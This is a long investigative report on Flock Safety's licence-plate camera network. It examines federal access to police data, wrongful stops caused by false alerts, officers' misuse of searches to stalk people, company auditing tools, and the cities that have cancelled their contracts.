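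In Washington state, the researchers found Border Patrol searches in the logs of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized them. They could not determine how the agency had gained access. The searches ran from at least May 9 to August 24, the same dates that Flock later published for the CBP pilot, so the pilot almost certainly explains them. Border Patrol probably gained access through national lookup. When Flock announced that it would stop adding federal users to the statewide and national pools, it implied that some had been in them. A department that joined a pool to share with other police could therefore have ended up sharing with Border Patrol too.

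The number of searches is less certain. Wyden's letter lists about 200 by CBP and 175 by HSI, while the University of Washington researchers describe thousands of Border Patrol searches in the Washington logs. Both could be right if the researchers counted log entries. If 200 searches each appeared in the logs of all 17 agencies whose data Border Patrol searched, they would produce 3,400 entries.

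### The company's changing statements

Flock's public account of its federal work has changed several times. In June 2025 Langley wrote that cooperation with federal agencies reflected "active choices" by local police and that there was no "back door" into the system. He did not mention that CBP was running its own searches that month.

After the CBP pilot became public in August, Langley (2025) admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that HSI had also had a pilot and that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users. He said that some of the company's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". Flock paused all its federal pilots, put federal agencies in their own category, and limited them to one-to-one sharing.

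In January 2026 Flock Safety stated on its website that it did not work with ICE "or any other sub-agency of the Department of Homeland Security". By October it had removed the part about Homeland Security, and the page listed seven past federal pilots going back to 2021, including one with the FBI. Flock still denies working with ICE at the top of the page. This may be true today, but Homeland Security Investigations, which is part of ICE, had a pilot with Flock the year before.

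Flock has maintained that customers own and control their data, and that it cannot override a customer's decision to refuse a federal agency.

The evidence from Washington partly supports this. The police in Olympia and Mount Vernon shared only with agencies in their own state, and their logs contain no searches by Border Patrol or for immigration enforcement. But Renton's and Prosser's sharing lists also had no federal or out-of-state agencies, and Border Patrol searched both cities' data. National lookup doesn't add names to that list, so an administrator who checked it could easily have concluded that the data was staying in Washington. Customers did have control, but they needed to know about every setting to use it.

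Flock has since simplified the controls. Since January 2026, administrators have been able to turn off all federal sharing with one switch. In August the company added what Watford, reporting for Stateline, calls "offense filtering", which gives communities more say over outside agencies' searches. In Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026), Langley says cities can use the new controls to block outside searches tied to immigration.

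These tools should stop most direct federal searches. They are less effective against searches that local officers run for federal agencies, because they depend on what the officer enters. An officer who types "ICE" will trigger a filter, but one who picks an ordinary offense and types "investigation" probably won't. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* found that thousands of agencies were still sharing their cameras with Florida's wildlife police at the end of January 2026.

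### The Johnson County search

The best-known network search took place on May 9, 2025, in Johnson County, Texas. A man had told the sheriff's office that his partner had taken pills to end her pregnancy. She wasn't at the house when deputies arrived. A sergeant who had not gone to the scene used a commercial database to identify her vehicle, then searched Flock for its plate.

EFF later obtained the search logs. The sergeant first searched a week of records from 17,684 cameras, then a month of records from 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks across the country. He gave the reason for both searches as "had an abortion, search for female".

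After 404 Media reported the search, Sheriff Adam King said that the woman's family had feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock repeated his account. Langley wrote that she was "never under criminal investigation" and that deputies had searched for her as a missing person. He called the coverage "clickbait-driven".

Police documents that EFF obtained contradict much of this. In a sworn affidavit, the lead detective described the case as a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus" and did not mention worried relatives. The abortion had taken place more than two weeks before the call, which makes an urgent fear of bleeding hard to believe. Deputies collected photographs, the envelope the pills had come in and the instructions for taking them. They also asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge the woman, and learned that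 Texas law did not allow it.

The sergeant's report partly supports the account that the search was about safety. He wrote that the man's story was "not making sense" and that he feared the man had hurt the woman and her children. His suspicion was reasonable. When the woman came to the sheriff's office a week later, she reported that her partner had choked her and put a gun to her head shortly after the abortion. Prosecutors later charged him in connection with the assault.

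But the sergeant wrote his report almost a month after the search, when the search was already a national story. He mentioned a large amount of blood at the house, a detail that isn't in the detective's affidavit. He also didn't explain why he had given the abortion as his reason for searching.

The sergeant may well have been worried about the woman, but he searched for her under the case number of an open death investigation in which his colleagues considered charging her. Flock's claim that she was never under criminal investigation is therefore misleading at best. In 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*, Flock's spokesman, Paris Lewbel, has since pointed out that the authorities explicitly stated they could not charge her. That is correct, but they knew this because they had looked into whether they could charge her.

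### Illinois and Evanston

The Texas search covered cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. An Illinois law that took effect in 2024 bars out-of-state police from searching the state's plate data to enforce laws against abortion or immigration offenses. To comply, Flock required out-of-state officers to attest that they would follow the Illinois rules before they could search cameras in Illinois.

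The attestation relied on officers keeping their word, and some did not. Flock admitted in June 2025 that some agencies outside Illinois had searched its cameras for prohibited reasons. It then began excluding Illinois cameras from any search whose stated reason contained certain terms. A search like the sergeant's would probably now return nothing from Illinois, unless the officer worded the reason differently.

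According to EFF, the Illinois Secretary of State promised a crackdown on illegal searches of plate data and asked the state's attorney general to look into the Texas case. The Chicago suburb of Evanston canceled its Flock contract later that year as the controversy over outside access grew. Flock then reinstalled cameras there, and the city covered them.

### Searching without cameras

At Mountain View's meeting in February 2026, Councilmember Chris Clark asked whether the police could keep searching Flock's database after the city's cameras were gone. His colleagues rejected the idea because they wanted no further relationship with the company. Several police agencies in Arizona already had this kind of access.

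*Arizona law enforcement quietly tapped Flock's national database through no-cost deals* (Markovich, 2026) reported that at least eight Arizona agencies without paid Flock contracts had run more than 110,000 searches over roughly four years. Some had free agreements with Flock, and others gained access through another agency. Officials told Markovich that in some cases Flock had approached them to offer free access. These agencies could search other communities' cameras without contributing any of their own or asking a council to pay for a contract, which is usually when the public first hears about the cameras.

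Markovich, who reports for the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting, used logs published by Have I Been Flocked. The website has logs from only a fraction of Flock's customers, so the true total is probably much higher. Phoenix accounted for more than 100,000 of the searches she found.

Jeri Williams, then Phoenix's police chief, signed the agreement with Flock in June 2021, and it never went before the city council. The department already had plate readers from Motorola Solutions and access to that company's national search tool. An estimated 200 or more officers also used Flock. A city spokesperson told Markovich that Flock had helped them solve murders and missing-person cases and identify people suspected of shooting a police officer. Lauren Kuby, a Democratic state senator who represents part of the Phoenix area, called such agreements a "massive loophole".

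Phoenix chose not to renew its agreement in the summer of 2026, but its police kept searching the database for months afterward. The spokesperson said Flock had been slow to remove their access.

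## Plymouth, Minnesota: a wrong alert and a police stop

On Sunday, June 28, 2026, four police cars boxed in a Range Rover outside a Kohl's department store in Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis. Officers with their hands on their guns ordered the driver and his wife out. The driver was Joel Feder, who runs the car news site The Drive and was testing the $155,000 vehicle for a week. The police thought its plates were stolen because Flock's cameras had been sending them alerts about it for days.

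Feder's *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* (2026) describes a tense hour in the parking lot. The police had kept losing the car because he parked it in his garage. When a camera detected it turning into the store that day, they set up the stop and flew a drone overhead. They checked the vehicle identification number and found no problem, but they still believed the plates were stolen. Feder asked to see the evidence, and an officer showed him two pictures on a phone. The plate in them clearly read 34 10 DTM, but the police were looking for 34 DTM.

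New Jersey gives car manufacturers special plates with two small digits between the large characters. A different Jaguar Land Rover plate, 34 03 DTM, had gone missing during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. According to Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, the loss was reported to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. At some point between that report and the hotlist entry, the two small digits were dropped and the plate was recorded as stolen instead of lost.

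Any of the company's cars with a plate matching 34 ## DTM could now set off an alert wherever police used the list. A Plymouth officer told Feder that police were tracking four others around Minnesota that week. Police in Nebraska soon stopped another car journalist, Tim Esterdahl, in a Range Rover with the plate 34 08 DTM. He had read Feder's article and could explain the mistake, but the officer couldn't verify the VIN because Jaguar Land Rover had never sold the car. Esterdahl wrote that the stop lasted 90 minutes in 98-degree heat and that the officer "did exactly what he was supposed to do".

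Flock says its software worked. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's chief communications officer, Joshua Thomas, who told The Drive that the system looked for the characters 34 DTM and found them. Police sometimes have only part of a plate, so they also want alerts for partial matches, and Flock trains officers to compare the picture with the listed number. Thomas blamed "errors of humans making mistakes" and said the small digits made no difference, because the system would have flagged the car even with full-size digits.

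Partial matching is useful when a witness remembers half a plate, but nobody had meant to enter a partial plate here. Jalopnik found no sign that the system distinguishes a partial match from a full one. An alert showing "5 of 7 characters match" would have given the officers a reason to look again. Flock designed the alerts, so it shares the blame with whoever typed the entry. The Plymouth police also had days to notice the two extra digits in the pictures.

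### How alerts go wrong

The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) reports at least 27 cases since 2018 in which police stopped or arrested innocent people after errors involving fixed plate readers. The institute attributed about a third of these cases to machine errors and the rest to human errors. Officers pointed guns at people in nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases. The institute's list has since grown to 37 incidents, 29 of them involving Flock.

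The simplest machine error is a misread character. The software confuses similar shapes, such as 0 and O or 2 and 7, and dirt or a plate frame can make misreads more likely. In February 2026, a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread a digit on an SUV's license plate, and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. One of the officers told them afterwards, "I'm not gonna say they're completely perfect."

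The software can also match the wrong car when it reads every character correctly, because two states, or two types of plate in one state, can use the same number. In Sedgwick County, Kansas, in 2023, a Flock camera failed to distinguish a temporary plate from a permanent one, and deputies detained a couple at gunpoint. The institute doesn't describe any of its 37 incidents as a mix-up between states. Such errors must occur, since the company says its software identifies the state correctly just over 97% of the time, but an officer who looks at the picture can usually spot them.

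A mistaken or outdated hotlist entry is harder to catch because the plate on the car may match the list exactly. Police repeatedly pulled over three Colorado drivers after officers put their plates on a hotlist by mistake. In other cases, police recovered stolen rental cars but left their plates on the list, and officers later detained the next customers.

This kind of error is probably much more common than the institute's list suggests. 404 Media's *LAPD regularly pulled over innocent people* reports that Los Angeles police stopped 161 innocent people in two months because the department's system wrongly listed their cars as stolen. That is more than four times the institute's national total for eight years. More accurate cameras would not have prevented those stops, because the error was in the department's list of stolen cars.

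The remaining safeguard is the officer who receives the alert. The Roseville Police Department, near Sacramento, California, requires a dispatcher to compare the picture with the listed plate and call the agency that listed it to check that the plate is still wanted. Before stopping the car, officers must read the plate themselves and confirm the number with dispatch. In Plymouth, comparing the picture with the listed plate would have revealed the extra digits. Calling the sheriff's department in Los Angeles might not have helped, since it believed the plate was stolen.

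The institute found only one place that published how often these checks fail, Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops prompted by a Flock alert. Oak Park ended its contract in August 2025.

### Roseville's 1,427 alerts

Roseville's police also produced the best-known figure on wrong alerts. They reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen cars and cars linked to felonies, and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and the other 416 were correct. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

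Carscoops (2026), drawing on records that Business Insider obtained, dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024. In emails from those records, police supervisors complained of "blatant misreads", and a Flock product manager replied that he was "writing code as we speak". The software repeatedly read a 9 on one innocent driver's plate as an 8, which matched the plate of a stolen car, so the 1,011 misreads came from fewer than 1,011 cars.

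Flock doesn't dispute the problems but says Roseville is unusual because the city asked for rear-facing cameras, mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company normally recommends, and used older hardware. Height and distance could well make plates harder to read, but the other two reasons are weaker. Flock's standard cameras also photograph the backs of cars, and the company owns and maintains the equipment it leases, so it was at least partly responsible for the hardware's age.

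The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read. Headlines saying the cameras were wrong seven times out of ten therefore exaggerate. Even very accurate software can produce mostly false alerts, because so few passing cars are wanted.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A city's cameras make 1,000,000 scans, of which 100 are of cars that police want. One scan in 4,000 wrongly matches a plate on the hotlist. The system produces 250 false alerts and, if it catches every wanted car, 100 true ones. Of the 350 alerts, 71% are false, even though the software avoided a false match in 99.975% of its scans.

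Even if better software halved the rate of false matches, there would still be 125 false alerts for every 100 true ones, so 56% of alerts would be false. The share also depends on how often the cameras scan wanted cars. With the original error rate and only 50 such scans, 83% of alerts would be false. A quiet suburb can therefore have a higher percentage of false alerts than a city with many stolen cars, even with identical cameras.

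The example means that a standard installation could also send mostly false alerts, because wanted cars are so rare that even a low rate of false matches would make most alerts false. The checks before a stop therefore matter a great deal. Flock could still be right about Roseville, since a poor camera position would raise the rate of false matches. Roseville had to deal with about ten false alerts a week, but its checks worked.

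### How accurate are the cameras?

Flock's accuracy claims vary. The Institute for Justice cites a company claim that the cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass, while Jalopnik cites a claim of 99%. The claims may measure different things, since the lower figure could include cars the camera missed altogether. At 20 billion reads a month, they imply 1.4 billion or 200 million errors. Most of these errors would not cause false alerts, because most misread plates don't match anything on a hotlist.

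Critics also cite a 10% error rate, which they attribute to a 2021 test by IPVM, a research company that tests security equipment. Da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* repeats the figure without naming the tester or explaining what counted as an error. Misreading a character, getting the state wrong and missing a car have very different consequences, so the figure is hard to use.

A Flock spokesperson objected that IPVM had run its tests in "a Philadelphia indoor lab", whereas Flock's cameras operate outdoors. IPVM replied that this was false, and Flock retracted the claim. IPVM also says that it offered for two years to buy Flock's products at full price and that Flock blocked every purchase. IPVM's newer rankings cover seven other manufacturers but not Flock. If Flock thinks the old result is unfair, it could let IPVM run a new test.

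### Three arrests

In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a camera misread a 7 as a 2 on the license plate of Brandon Upchurch's red Dodge Ram, triggering a stolen-vehicle alert. Officers held him at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours. He later received a $35,000 settlement, according to da Costa. Officers would have found the error if they had checked the plate carefully before drawing their guns.

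In San Diego in November 2025, the camera data was correct and should have cleared the suspect. Police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo with tinted windows after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number, so they searched by vehicle description and found a similar car. They were also looking for a man in a gray hoodie, but Hugo Parra, a passenger in the car, was wearing a white one, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026). Flock's record showed the car five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers still arrested all three people in the car, and Parra spent nearly a month in jail. The department now faces a lawsuit.

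On October 4, 2025, a Dodge Durango made an unsafe lane change on Interstate 4 in Volusia County, Florida, and caused a chain of collisions that killed three people. The driver fled. Lindsey Isaacs, a 23-year-old Florida woman, drove a black Durango, and Flock's cameras had recorded it on the interstate near the crash that night.

Much of the other evidence pointed away from her. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that investigators found maroon paint on the struck vehicle. A witness had also described a maroon car and given part of a plate number that didn't match hers. Accounts of her car's condition differ. According to Reason, it had no visible damage, but The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash* says investigators claimed to have found damage consistent with the crash. WFTV, a local television station, mentions only "smudges".

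State troopers went to the home of a Florida woman's parents and told them she had been in a fatal crash, and they thought at first that she had died. FOX 35's *Florida Woman wrongly arrested for deadly hit-and-run shares experience* describes how the Florida Highway Patrol seized her car and told her months later, in April, to turn herself in. She had to leave her job. She told a Senate hearing in September that she had faced eight felony counts, including vehicular homicide, and spent 13 days in jail, part of it in solitary confinement.

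Prosecutors grew worried about the lack of evidence and brought in a more senior Highway Patrol team. Isaacs's attorney also presented a time-distance analysis, which calculates where a car could have been at a given moment. Prosecutors dropped every charge against Isaacs, and someone else now faces charges over the crash. WOGX's *Woman files lawsuit after wrongful arrest* reports that Isaacs is suing the Highway Patrol.

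Smalley (2026), in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*, writes that the data in the Isaacs case "was wrong". But in the other accounts, the cameras correctly recorded a black Durango on the interstate. The mistake was to treat its presence there as evidence that it had caused the crash. A search like this finds only cars that passed a camera, and a match can look more suspicious than it should if the police don't know how many other cars of that model were on the road.

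Flock says an alert is only a lead, and officers would have avoided all three arrests if they had followed that advice. But the company also sells its system as a fast way to find suspects, and an officer expecting an armed car thief has little time to study a picture.

### Plymouth ends its contract

Plymouth's council first approved plate readers in 2023, and the city had 16 permanent Flock cameras by 2026. On September 22, almost three months after the stop, the council voted 6–1 to end the contract.

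Feder (2026), in *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped*, links the vote to his own case. Someone did ask about the stop, and Police Chief Eric Fadden had prepared a slide in case the question came up. But Kelley (2026), in *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras*, says the council's reasons were data privacy and falling public trust in the company. The stop probably added to the distrust, but the main worry was who else could search the data.

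The police had already tried to answer that worry by saying that they had never shared camera data with federal agencies and had recently stopped sharing it with about 36 other police departments. According to a resident who attended the meeting, Fadden explained that the city had become concerned about searches of data from counties farther north for immigration purposes. Minnesota law limits the use of plate data to criminal investigations, but the Minnesota Star Tribune had found that federal agencies got Flock data for civil immigration enforcement through local police.

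Councilmember Joel Spoonheim said the cameras could save lives when used by Plymouth's own officers. The police department credited the cameras with helping to detain suspects after a drive-by shooting and to find a domestic assault suspect. Spoonheim still voted to end the contract, because people outside the city might get the data and not follow the same ethics. He also pointed out that a cyberattack had hit Plymouth's water system in July.

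Mayor Jeffry Wosje cast the only vote against. He said he was weighing residents' safety against "basically the bad PR that Flock has", and that he could take "a little heat". He was running for re-election in November against the deputy mayor, who voted with the majority. Wosje understated his colleagues' case, since the immigration searches were a real problem as well as bad publicity.

The police suspended their Flock accounts the next morning and told the company about the vote, then sent a formal letter. In Feder's *My City Canceled Flock's Contract. Flock Ignored It* (2026), Fadden says he heard only from Flock's local representative, not from its head office or lawyers. After more than a week, he had his staff unplug the cameras to be sure they weren't recording. The city couldn't simply get rid of them because Flock owns them. On October 23 they were still up, and Fadden had no date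 for their removal.

On November 4 Feder found a contractor on a ladder at Rockford Road, replacing one of the unplugged cameras. The man said Flock had hired him and that the old camera was "broken" (Feder, 2026, *Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged*). This was most likely a routine repair order, since a camera without power stops sending pictures and looks faulty when checked remotely. But Flock had known about the council's vote for six weeks. Fadden said his department had not known about the replacement and was sending someone to look into it.

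## Columbus, Ohio: officers who searched for private reasons

On September 3, 2026, Mayor Andrew Ginther of Columbus, Ohio, suspended the city's use of Flock cameras because a police officer seemed to have used them to track one car. A USA Today database showed that the officer, Melvin Tellis, had searched for the same plate 272 times between November 2023 and December 2024, according to Columbus Navigator. Police Chief Elaine Bryant said the searches did not appear to be part of an investigation, but she didn't say who owned the car. The department relieved Tellis of duty.

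Ginther had defended the cameras until then. WYSU's *Ginther suspends Columbus' use of Flock license plate cameras* (2026) quotes him saying the news had "shaken my trust", but he still promised to fight "like hell" to keep the cameras with better safeguards. The city council would decide whether to renew the contract, and Tellis had been on the team that guards its members. The next day the police began putting black plastic bags over the city's 65 cameras. WYSU's *Columbus begins covering up the city's 65 Flock cameras* (2026) notes that dozens of other cameras in the area belonging to Ohio State University, the state transportation department and local governments stayed uncovered.

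Other cases came to light around Columbus that year. In August, two officers in the suburb of Reynoldsburg resigned. They may have made as many as 100 personal searches, and one had looked up a former domestic partner (Vugrincic, *Former Reynoldsburg Police officers made dozens of personal searches on surveillance cameras*, 2026). The reports of misuse prompted the Franklin County sheriff to review his own office's searches. The review flagged a deputy, who was later suspended for a month (WYSU, *Franklin County Sheriff's Office investigating potential misuse of Flock cameras by deputy*, 2026). By late September, a second Columbus officer was under investigation (WHIO, *2nd police officer from same department under investigation for alleged misuse*, 2026).

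On December 2 the city announced that it would not renew its Flock contract, which expires on December 25 (Shillcock, 2026, *Columbus will not renew Flock camera contract after reported misuse*). Council President Shannon Hardin, who is running against Ginther for mayor in 2027, said that "the public trust has been broken" and that most councilmembers would have opposed a renewal. Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026) also quotes Ginther, who wants an independent audit and "the right partner" before the city considers plate readers again. Columbus may therefore lease cameras from one of Flock's competitors. J News Network's *Columbus will not renew its Flock license plate reader contract, mayor says* (2026) notes that the mayor's statement did not explain what would happen to the data the cameras had already collected.

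In July, Deputy Chief Tim Myers had warned reporters that without the cameras "we will solve fewer crimes", and called this "demonstrable and beyond dispute". WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026) reports his claim that the cameras had helped with about 60% of the previous year's homicides. In one double murder that December, the cameras tracked the suspect as he drove away. They seem to have mattered a lot in that case, but the 60% presumably includes murders that detectives would have solved anyway.

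### The audit that missed him

Columbus police had finished an audit of their Flock data two months before the suspension. It covered 19.6 million searches of the city's cameras since November 2023, the month the searches for that plate began, but it didn't flag Tellis.

The published findings were about immigration-related searches, which many residents had been worried about. The auditors identified more than 15,000 searches that might have been of this kind, nearly all by outside agencies. An auditor can find many such searches by looking for words like "ICE" in the reasons officers gave.

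Private searches are harder to find this way, because an officer tracking a former girlfriend won't give that as the reason. An auditor has to look for patterns instead. In Columbus, this would have meant setting aside searches by outside agencies and counting how often each officer searched for each plate. An officer who looked up one car between four and five times a week for more than a year would probably have ranked near the top.

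Myers said afterward that the department wanted "robust systems that can spot potential misuse early". It had already set filters to block searches related to immigration or reproductive care, but these would not have stopped searches like the 272 in Columbus unless the officer had mentioned one of those subjects.

### What an officer has to enter

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that a user with a login needs only a plate number, not a warrant, to search Flock's system. Each agency's leaders decide who gets a login. Police departments promise in their contracts to use the system only for "bona fide investigations", but Flock doesn't check each search against a case.

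WYSU's *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* (2026) reports that the officer also enters a reason in a text box, and that critics object that an officer can type anything there. In Menasha, Wisconsin, prosecutors charged an officer who had allegedly checked whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic. According to the criminal complaint, he admitted searching for her car and labeling the searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty.

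Privacy advocates want Flock to require a criminal case number for every search. An officer could still enter the number of an unrelated case, but an auditor could check that case file for a connection to the car, which isn't possible when the officer enters only a word like "investigation". Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and technology companies, warns that strict rules could "chill the use" of plate readers altogether. Police sometimes need to search before a case has a number, for instance when someone has just reported a kidnapping, so a workable rule would probably let officers add the number later.

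A search can also be logged under the wrong officer's name. Prosecutors charged an Indianapolis officer with using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Florida, a sheriff's deputy allegedly put a young actress on a watch list in Guardian, a rival product. A watch list works like a hotlist, so one entry can replace hundreds of searches. An auditor who only counts searches would miss that entry.

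### How the searches come to light

Marci Bakely of Jefferson, Georgia, couldn't understand how her former boyfriend always knew where she had been. She took her car to a mechanic three times to have it checked for trackers. In July 2024 he texted her that he had used a Flock camera and insisted it was a single lapse. Months later she heard about Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes search logs, and looked up her plate. He had searched for her car and her teenage daughter's car roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m.

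He was the police chief of a nearby town, so Bakely had no obvious person to complain to. A judge denied her a restraining order because she couldn't prove the abuse was continuing, and she had no access to records that would have shown his searches as they happened. He was arrested in November 2025 and died before his trial.

Langley has cited the case as evidence that Flock's safeguards work, since investigators used the search log. Prosecutors would find many of these cases much harder to prove without a log, and an officer who follows someone in his own car leaves no such record. But the log did not protect Bakely during the 13 months in which it recorded her former boyfriend's searches. Either nobody in his department was reading it, or nobody was willing to confront the chief.

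The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* found that most known stalking cases came to light after victims complained, and that departments had discovered only a few themselves. In Milwaukee, an officer allegedly searched for his partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times in two months, and the victims found out by checking their plates on Have I Been Flocked.

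Reporters found other cases by looking for odd patterns in published logs. The institute credits journalists' inquiries with exposing at least five cases, including two in Florida in September 2026. In Highland Heights, Ohio, the police chief learned from the Washington Post that a part-time dispatcher had been searching for particular plates for two years. News 5 Cleveland reports that his department had no specific policy on plate readers until then.

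Outsiders have some advantages in finding searches made for private reasons. A victim knows which plate to look up and has a strong reason to do it, while a supervisor faces thousands of searches that mostly look routine. A reporter can compare many departments at once and doesn't have to accuse a colleague. But police departments have records of every search by their own users, while outsiders see only the logs that agencies release.

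Some departments do catch their own officers. Reynoldsburg's police chief said internal audits had uncovered the misuse there, according to WHIO's *2 Ohio officers resign after alleged Flock camera misuse* (2026). *Michigan City police officer resigns amid investigation into Flock camera searches* (Gallenberger, 2026) describes an Indiana department whose routine audit found searches that broke its rules. At least six entries in the institute's own list also credit an audit, four of them from May 2026 or later, so internal checks may be improving.

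### What departments publish

Many police departments describe how they use Flock on a public web page called a transparency portal. Each department chooses much of what appears there. The ACLU of Rhode Island complains that some departments in the state don't list the outside agencies that can search their cameras, and that even more don't list the communities whose cameras they can search. A resident of Warwick, for example, can't tell how many other places the city's police search when they look up a plate.

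A portal with only general information wouldn't have helped Bakely either. To recognize misuse, an outsider needs records of individual searches that show when one user keeps looking up the same plate. A monthly total wouldn't reveal this, because in a department that makes 5,000 searches a month, 20 searches for an ex-wife's car would be 0.4% of the total.

Official data is also lacking on how many cameras there are and where they are. The Pew Research Center's study of the cameras' locations and reported use, *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), had to take their number and locations from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map that anyone can edit. It put the total at more than 100,000.

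### How common is it?

The Washington Post found at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, the exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. The Institute for Justice now lists more stalking cases than that, most of them from 2024 or later. Nearly all the accused faced criminal charges and lost their jobs.

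Some officers are accused of making thousands of searches. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, searched more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew, according to the institute. A sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces over 400 felony charges for more than 6,000 searches. Five Indianapolis officers face charges in cases from August and September 2026. The accused also include dispatchers, an intelligence analyst and a supervisor in a police camera center.

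Flock replies that these people are a small share of its 140,000 active users. By the Post's count, the share is about one in 3,000. That figure includes only offenders who were caught, over several years, and compares them with everyone who uses the system now. It is a minimum, and nobody knows how far below the true figure it is.

The ACLU of South Dakota makes the same point about Flock's claim that the recent arrests prove its auditing works. The audits could be catching 95% of offenders or 5%. With 50 known cases, the total would be about 53 offenders at the first rate and 1,000 at the second.

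The timing of the cases also suggests that the count depends heavily on how closely people look for misuse. The institute lists 34 cases under July, August and September 2026, more than twice as many as under the first half of the year. Greater scrutiny probably explains much of the increase. The Post published its investigation in early August, other news organizations were searching the logs, and many departments began audits in response. A department that checks carefully will therefore often look worse than one that never checks.

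The police in Niceville, Florida, fired an officer over 192 improper searches. He told the Post that "pretty much everybody" in his department misused the system, but his chief replied that an audit had found only one person breaking the rules. The officer had an interest in making his conduct seem normal, and the chief had the opposite interest. An outside audit of a random sample of departments would show how common misuse is much more reliably than either man's account, but there doesn't seem to have been one.

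### Audit Assistance

In April 2026 Flock introduced Audit Assistance, a feature that automatically scans officers' searches for suspicious activity. For example, it flags users who repeatedly look up the same vehicle or search while off duty. The feature was optional for departments at first, but Flock made it mandatory after the Post's investigation and the wave of arrests that summer.

The tool soon led to an arrest. NBC Palm Springs' *Kentucky Officer Accused of Misusing Flock Cameras 2,000 Times* (2026) reports that the tool flagged an officer in Shively, a suburb of Louisville, who had allegedly searched for his ex-girlfriend's two vehicles 2,048 times from January through May. She had an order of protection against him, according to the Institute for Justice, but he could still search for her cars.

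The tool succeeded here, but the case was easy. The officer averaged almost 14 searches a day, so a simple count would have picked him out within a week. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well the tool would detect someone who looks up an ex twice a month. The arrest came in August, months after the searches.

Setting the threshold is difficult because a detective may have good reason to look up a suspect's car every day, and an officer called in at night may search outside normal hours. If the tool flags every such search, supervisors will spend their time clearing honest officers and may stop paying attention. Patient offenders will escape notice if it flags only extreme cases. Either way, somebody has to compare the flags with the case files, and in a small department that person may be a friend of the officer, or the chief who is doing the searching.

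The shorter retention period that Flock began recommending in August should make misuse easier to spot. An officer can reconstruct a year of someone's recorded movements with 13 well-timed searches if the system keeps records for 30 days, but would need 53 if it keeps them for seven. Thirteen searches in a year would hardly look suspicious. The shorter period also limits how much an officer can learn from one impulsive search.

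Closer auditing does seem to turn up more cases of misuse. Three deputies resigned from the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, while it was still auditing its staff's use of Flock, according to WSB-TV's *3 deputies resign from Hall County Sheriff’s Office after Flock Safety audit* (2026). All three had worked there for at least three years. But these resignations don't show how many offenders an audit misses. The ACLU of South Dakota wants an independent evaluator to test Flock's tool. The evaluator could, for example, plant invented patterns of misuse in a copy of a department's log and count how many the tool finds.

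Langley says that Flock can't change human nature but can make sure that officers who misuse the system "will be held accountable". This will deter officers only if they expect somebody to notice. To reduce the opportunities for misuse, Milwaukee's police took away most officers' access to the Flock database, and Lufkin's disabled all of its cameras. Before the Columbus council rejected the contract, Ginther had proposed measures including an outside analysis of searches every two months and a seven-day retention period.

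### When misuse is a crime

No federal law governs how police use plate readers, though members of Congress have proposed several. State laws vary, and many of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies write their own rules. An officer may therefore face prison in one state for searches that are not a crime in another.

Georgia has a specific offense for misusing a license plate reader system. Prosecutors in Savannah charged three police employees with it, so they didn't have to prove that the searches amounted to stalking. Elsewhere, prosecutors have relied on broader laws against computer crime, stalking or official misconduct.

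The sentences have varied too. A former deputy received six years in prison after a California jury convicted him on ten charges. But he had also followed his former fiancée around town and hidden a camera in her roommate's bathroom. A Florida officer who showed his girlfriend videos of her driving got five years of probation and a $618 fine.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, looked up his wife's car several times a day after a prosecutor complained about him to the state. He said he was checking whether the system was reliable. Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, concluded that he couldn't prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, because misusing plate readers is not in itself a crime under state law. The sheriff left office without facing charges, and Labrador is now working with legislators to change the law.

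## Dunwoody, Georgia: what the company can see and how well it protects it

Jason Hunyar, who lives in the Atlanta suburb of Dunwoody, used a public records request to get the access logs of his city's Flock system. The logs showed that Flock sales employees had been opening live cameras around town, including some inside the Marcus Jewish Community Center that covered the pool, fitness studios and a children's gymnastics room. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* (April 2026) reported that employees had also viewed a playground and a school, and had used the feeds to demonstrate Flock's products to police departments around the country.

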